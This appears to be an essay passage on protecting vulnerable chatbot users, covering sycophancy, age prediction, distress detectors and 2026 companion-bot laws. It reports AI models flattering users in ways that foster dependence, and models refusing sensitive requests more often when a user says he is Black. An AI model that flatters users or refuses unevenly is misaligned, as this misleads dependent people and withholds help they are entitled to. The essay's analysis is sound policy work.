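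A person who wrote three levels lower on one aspect of fluency would get replies scored 0.12 to 0.42 points lower, which could cancel the benefit of a much larger model. But poor grammar did little harm in itself, and among requests with similar meanings, weaker grammar went with slightly better replies. Some of the loss probably arose because less developed requests gave the models less information. Another model graded the replies, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's (a rank correlation of 0.55). The study also covered only first replies to writing tasks, so it doesn't show that less fluent users get more false answers.

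Other studies also found a gap. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports that second-language English and typing errors each lowered the quality of conversation, by amounts that differed between models. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models made more errors in languages such as Swahili and Burmese. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), software agents that search and act on a person's email did worse when the request was in a non-standard dialect. The model with the best ordinary performance had results that changed significantly in the most conditions, so using a stronger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. However, the test requests contained as many dialect features as possible, which makes this a worst case.

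Dialect doesn't always count against the user. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 replies from two open-weight models on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. The models refused more often when a user said he was Black, but hardly ever when the request was in African American or Singaporean English. Replies to requests in dialect were slightly closer to the reference text but also more negative in tone. A model can withhold information from users who mention their identity, yet be less cautious than usual with those who write in dialect.

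The 2026 evidence shows that unequal quality persists, at least in many open-weight models. It does not establish how large the gap is in the strongest commercial assistants of late 2026, or whether the gap affects factual accuracy as much as writing quality.

When a model is less accurate for some users, they have less reason to defer to it, but deferring usually still helps them. Even at 69% accuracy, the older Claude model would have helped a less educated Iranian who could answer only half of the science questions alone. But a published accuracy of 96% would have misled that person about how much to trust it, and someone who could score 75% alone would have done worse by deferring.

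Health advice that is harmless for one person may be dangerous for another. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from four countries in the Global South. In all four, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. This doesn't prove that the models' advice got worse, because people may have brought more serious problems to newer models, but users can't assume a newer model is safer for them. Where doctors are scarce, the realistic alternative is often the user's own guess, so the deference rule has to compare the model's advice with that guess.

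## Protecting users whose trust is misplaced

A company can protect users by changing its chatbot for everyone or by treating some users differently. Changing it for everyone requires no judgement about who is vulnerable, but it also affects people who were managing well. Treating some users differently avoids this, but the company has to identify the vulnerable ones, which usually means examining what people write.

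### Changing the chatbot for everyone

A company can make a model less sycophantic without knowing anything about the user. It changes the training, for example by giving users' approval less weight, and tests how the model responds to people who are wrong. Ordinary adults are also swayed by flattery, so reserving honest answers for vulnerable users would leave out most of the people flattery misleads.

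In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from its new model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. This result describes the model's answers and doesn't show that anyone became less dependent on it. A company can overcorrect and produce a model that argues for the sake of it or seems cold. Averages can hide flattery of a small group, as in the experiments with simulated therapy users, so tests need to include users who reward flattery.

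Reminders that the chatbot is a machine are simpler. According to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702*, companion chatbots in New York must tell all users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and every three hours while the conversation continues. The system only has to track time, so it can't misjudge anyone. But almost no one will see the three-hour reminders, since even the heaviest user in the 28-day trial of ChatGPT averaged 28 minutes a day.

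A notice that a chatbot isn't human may not help the people who most need it either, because someone who believes the chatbot is a sentient machine already knows it isn't human. A notice that it has no feelings might do more, as Banks and Li's experiment with descriptions of a Replika character suggests. But their participants had only just met the character, and such a notice may have little effect on someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year.

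Break prompts and time limits are based on how long someone uses a chatbot, which is a poor sign of dependence. OpenAI has added break prompts to long ChatGPT sessions, and California will soon require default time limits for children. A limit can also interrupt a pupil writing an essay or someone talking about suicide. The best evidence for breaks is an experiment in which people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. However, they had agreed to stop completely, and a prompt that users can dismiss may have much less effect.

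A chatbot can also refer people to a friend, a doctor or a helpline, but this may not help people who turned to a chatbot because they had nobody to confide in. For those who do have someone, practical help with making contact, such as rehearsing a hard conversation, may work better than just suggesting that they talk to that person.

### Treating users differently by age

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes how ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The system uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active and how they use the service over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user discusses. If the system predicts that the user is under 18, or the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence, romantic role play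 and unhealthy dieting.

Some adults end up in the teenage version by mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adult subscribers during the test and the wider rollout. They can regain full access by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside verification company. A 15-year-old whom the system classifies as an adult has no such reason to complain, so complaints reveal only one kind of mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that the predictions are imperfect but gives no error rates in either document and no evidence of whether teenagers fare better.

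Even a good system would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose one user in ten is under 18, and the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. Two-thirds of its flags would be right, but among 900 million weekly users, it would put about 40 million adults in the teenage version.

Parental controls avoid much of this guesswork, because a parent links their account to the child's. Parents can then set quiet hours, control memory and receive an alert if ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress, but they can't read the conversations. The controls work only if the parent takes part and the child uses the linked account. They may also fail some of the children who most need them. A child may have turned to AI after a parent failed to help, and an alert could then go to the person the child was avoiding.

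### Detecting distress

A distress detector estimates from the conversation whether the user is in danger. The system can then show a helpline number, alert a parent or pass the conversation to another model. OpenAI passes some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to models it considers safer. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that a classifier on its Claude app would bring up crisis services when it detected a risk of suicide or self-harm.

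Severe distress is rare among conversations, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. Sharma and colleagues rated about 1 in 300 Claude conversations as involving severe vulnerability. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 30,000 conversations, 100 involve severe vulnerability and the detector catches 90. It also flags 2% of the other 29,900, or 598. The share of alerts that are right is therefore

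90 / (90 + 598) = 13%

Changing the detector has these effects:

| Detector | Severe cases caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 90 | 598 | 13% |
| Catches all, wrongly flags 2% | 100 | 598 | 14% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2%, then repeats the check on its alerts | 81 | 12 | 87% |

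Catching every severe case barely improves the accuracy of the alerts, because nearly all the errors are false alarms about the much larger group of people who are not in danger. Adding a second check improves accuracy a great deal but misses nine more real cases. The last row assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic if both use the same text, since both could wrongly flag a novelist drafting a suicide note.

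Human review of every alert would be expensive. A service with 100 million conversations a day would get about 2.3 million alerts, and reviewing them at one minute each would take about 4,800 people working eight-hour days. Ordinary users would also see false alarms fairly often. If the errors were independent, someone with ten harmless conversations a week would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in any week.

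Whether 13% is good enough depends on how the company responds to an alarm. There are about 6.6 false alarms for each correct one, so a response is worthwhile only if it does at least 6.6 times as much good in a real case as it does harm in a false one. Showing a helpline number that the user can ignore probably meets that threshold. Calling the police or locking the account might not, and a company should have much stronger evidence before doing either.

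Evidence about the benefits is harder to find. The logs of the 19 users who reported harm show that chatbots could respond much better to suicidal thoughts, but making more referrals may not lead more people to get help. Companies could randomly vary how the chatbot makes a referral and record how many users contact the service.

### The law in December 2026

New York and California already regulate companion chatbots, and both have passed stricter laws for minors that take effect in 2027. California's is called Adam's Law. In Europe, the AI Act applies more generally, while the proposed KIDS Act would address companion features directly.

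| Measure | Whom it protects | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | All users | Notices that the companion isn't human, and a protocol for suicidal thoughts | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | A suicide protocol and, for known minors, a break reminder every three hours | In force since January 2026 |
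| California's Adam's Law | Under-18s | Age checks, time limits, parental controls, risk assessments and audits | Takes effect in January 2027, with most duties from July |
| New York's S. 9051-B | Under-18s | A ban on 12 kinds of feature, including flattery and simulated relationships | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | People vulnerable because of age, disability or socio-economic situation | A ban on exploiting that vulnerability | In force |
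| EU KIDS Act | Minors | No simulated relationships that are likely to create emotional dependency | Proposed in September 2026 |

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) contains a similar duty and lets people sue if a violation injures them. From July 2027, it also requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Those counts will be hard to interpret, because a higher count could mean that a company found more people in danger or raised more false alarms.

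Other states are following. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all 12 states with such laws require crisis protocols and a disclosure that the user is talking to AI. Hawaii's law was in force by September 2026, and nine more take effect in 2027. Oregon's law sets an unusually high standard by requiring providers to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot responds if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

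Besides crises, Adam's Law covers children's everyday use of chatbots. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a child's default settings will limit a session to one hour and total use to two hours a day. The defaults also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and only a parent can change them. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, using "excessive praise or flattery" or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

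In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) explain that the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. Operators must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. Few companies will want to limit adults to an hour at a time, so most will probably check ages. App stores and operating systems will supply an age bracket for many users, but people who use a web browser may have to get a facial age estimate or show identification.

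Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for children. It removes SB 243's special rules for known minors, apparently from January, but most of the replacements don't apply until July. In between, California would no longer require that children be reminded every three hours to take a break, although the suicide protocol would stay in force.

The new law in New York is shorter and broader. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) requires operators to withhold outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy" or imply a personal relationship with the user, unless they have used an approved method to establish that the user is an adult. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the state attorney general could seek damages or even the shutdown of a chatbot. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*,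 Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. For example, a tutor that tells a discouraged pupil "good question" could be encouraging or flattering. California's wording handles this case better because it covers only disproportionate praise.

New York's rules on memory could also make distress harder to detect. A chatbot may not use what a minor told it about their health, well-being or personal matters more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. It also may not bring up the minor's emotions unprompted. These rules make it harder to exploit a lonely teenager, but read literally, they could stop a chatbot from noticing that a teenager who sounded hopeless on Monday sounds worse on Wednesday. California makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe.

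Adults get less protection from these laws, even though the flattery experiments recruited adults. In the EU, Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) as those related to age, disability or socio-economic conditions. Severe, lasting depression might count as a disability, but loneliness after a divorce probably wouldn't count by itself. To be prohibited, a system must also have the aim or effect of "materially distorting" behaviour and involve significant harm, which can be psychological. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* says the distortion must go beyond lawful persuasion. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

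The KIDS Act would be more specific about companions. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. Although a company can check in an afternoon whether a chatbot claims to love the user, it would need months to find out whether the chatbot makes people dependent, and by then it may have released another model.

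The US still has no equivalent federal law. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House approved a child-safety package in June. A Senate committee has since advanced four rival proposals, some of them on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* quotes senators who called the House package "toothless".

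States have also used older consumer-protection laws. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over what they call unfounded claims of safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. The courts have not yet ruled on these allegations. If the states win, adults could gain protection from flattery without a new law about chatbots.

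### Profiling, paternalism and stigma

A company that identifies lonely or anxious users to protect them could also use that information to sell to them. It might put anxious users on a list for extra safeguards, and a later manager might use the same list to predict who will pay the most to keep a companion. Training on user ratings could also produce this kind of targeting without anyone intending it.

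A change of owner can add to the risk if a company's privacy promises don't bind the buyer. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a filing by 40 attorneys general in the company's bankruptcy case. They want any sale to protect users' private conversations, many of which are about mental health and relationships. They also warned that a buyer could reverse the restrictions Character.AI had voluntarily placed on what minors could do on the platform.

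A company doesn't have to keep what it detects about users. Persona deletes selfies and IDs within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. New York requires companies to delete information collected for an age check immediately after the attempt, with some legal exceptions. A distress detector could trigger a response and then discard its score. But the company would still hold the conversation, so deleting the score mainly prevents casual misuse. Adults who don't want OpenAI to estimate their age from their behaviour can stop it only by verifying their age with Persona.

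Profiling users for personality traits would also be inaccurate. More anxiously attached ChatGPT users tended to write more emotional words, with a correlation of 0.31. If both measures follow a bell curve and a company flagged the 10% of users who wrote the most emotional words, about 22% of those flagged would be among the 10% most anxiously attached. That is better than the 10% expected by chance, but the company would still wrongly label nearly four in five of the users it flagged. More data might improve the prediction, but would intrude more on users' privacy.

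Users can find a label insulting even when it is accurate. An adult with depression may resent getting a more restricted chatbot than their neighbour, and may hide their symptoms to avoid the restrictions. De Freitas told Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. If he is right, a company that treats every attachment as a symptom will restrict some people who were benefiting from theirs.

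*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, raises a related objection on behalf of children. It argues that age verification and blanket bans are ineffective ideas borrowed from social media policy, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. This is a good argument against cutting teenagers off from useful tools, but parental controls will do least for children whose parents are absent or part of the problem.

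The paternalism objection is strongest when a company takes something away without asking, and much weaker when users can refuse what it offers. Adults could choose their own quiet hours, or name a friend for the chatbot to suggest calling if they sound desperate. People who set this up while calm are using their own judgement to protect themselves during a bad week. This won't help those who never see a problem coming, but it avoids most of the stigma.

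### When protection takes away the companion

Protective measures can also hurt people who have already bonded with a chatbot. De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts to Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users found colder and less sycophantic.

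The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The language of loss on both forums suggests that some people experienced the update as more than a software change, but these figures don't show how many users grieved. People who post on Reddit are often unusually keen users, and an unpopular update may bring in people who had never posted before. Some of the anger at GPT-5 may have been ordinary annoyance about a product, and the posts can't show whether anyone became clinically depressed.

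The reaction to GPT-5 complicates the case for reducing sycophancy, because making a model flatter less may protect millions of people while upsetting those most attached to its old manner. GPT-5 also replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days of their complaints, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Bringing it back gave them time to adjust, but it also gave people who couldn't bear to lose the model a reason to subscribe, so a company in this position can profit from the attachment it is supposed to be reducing.

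Companies can still retire a harmful model. They can announce the change early, explain what will be different, let users save their conversations and phase the old version out. In November 2025, Character.AI phased out open-ended chats for under-18s by reducing the daily time allowed before ending them. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance and saw a smaller rise in negative posts than Replika did, but the products differ too much to conclude that the warning was the reason.

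A New York law may soon cause a similar loss. From 1 January 2027, it will bar chatbots from acting as a minor's friend or partner, with no transition period for teenagers who already have such a chatbot. Some may feel relieved, but others could suddenly lose something they relied on. Companies can soften this by warning teenagers now and helping them find someone to talk to.

### What should trigger protection

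Apart from age, traits are a poor basis for deciding whom to protect. Neither loneliness nor anxiety predicts attachment or dependence well enough to single out individuals. Trait labels also persist, so someone whom a company marked as anxiously attached in March might still face restrictions in November, even after becoming more secure.

Age is a partial exception, because the law already gives children special protection and a birth date is much easier to verify than a fear of rejection. But age is still a crude guide to who needs protection, since the restrictions end when a user turns 18, even if they are just as attached to a companion as they were the day before.

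States such as distress are more useful because they change when a person's needs change. Judging by the Israeli survey of support-seeking, a company that could measure distress would gain little from measuring anxious attachment as well. But a chatbot usually has to infer distress from words, and some people joke when they are desperate. It can ask adults directly, although asking too often will annoy people who are fine.

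Behaviour in the conversation is usually the best trigger for safeguards, because the system can respond to what the person is doing without deciding what kind of person they are. Suppose Denise, the invented letting agent, asks her assistant at two in the morning to write a message ending a relationship, then asks for the fourth time whether her boyfriend is lying. The assistant can tell her that it has heard only her side, that asking again won't give it new information, and that she could save the draft until morning. It can do this without scoring her attachment, and if it has misread her, she can ignore it and send the message.

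The response should also depend on the stakes. If someone is about to change a medication dose on a chatbot's advice, a prompt to check with a pharmacist is justified whether or not they are lonely. Showing the model's uncertainty could support such prompts but shouldn't replace them. Stronger action, such as alerting a parent, needs clearer evidence of danger because a false alarm does more harm.

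Behaviour is also an imperfect sign of misplaced trust. A patient with a new symptom may have good reason to repeat a question, while a dependent user may send short, cheerful messages that look like everyone else's. A slow decline may be visible only over several weeks, so detecting it requires some memory of earlier conversations. A company could limit the intrusion on privacy by keeping a count of recent warning signs that expires after a few weeks, instead of a lasting description of the person.

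Companies could test this approach on ordinary quarrels before using it in more dangerous situations. They could randomly assign adult volunteers either to an assistant that suggests waiting before sending an angry message or to one that simply writes it. A week later, they could ask both groups whether they sent the message and whether they regret what they did. Comparing the results for lonely, anxious and other volunteers would show whether any group needed different treatment.
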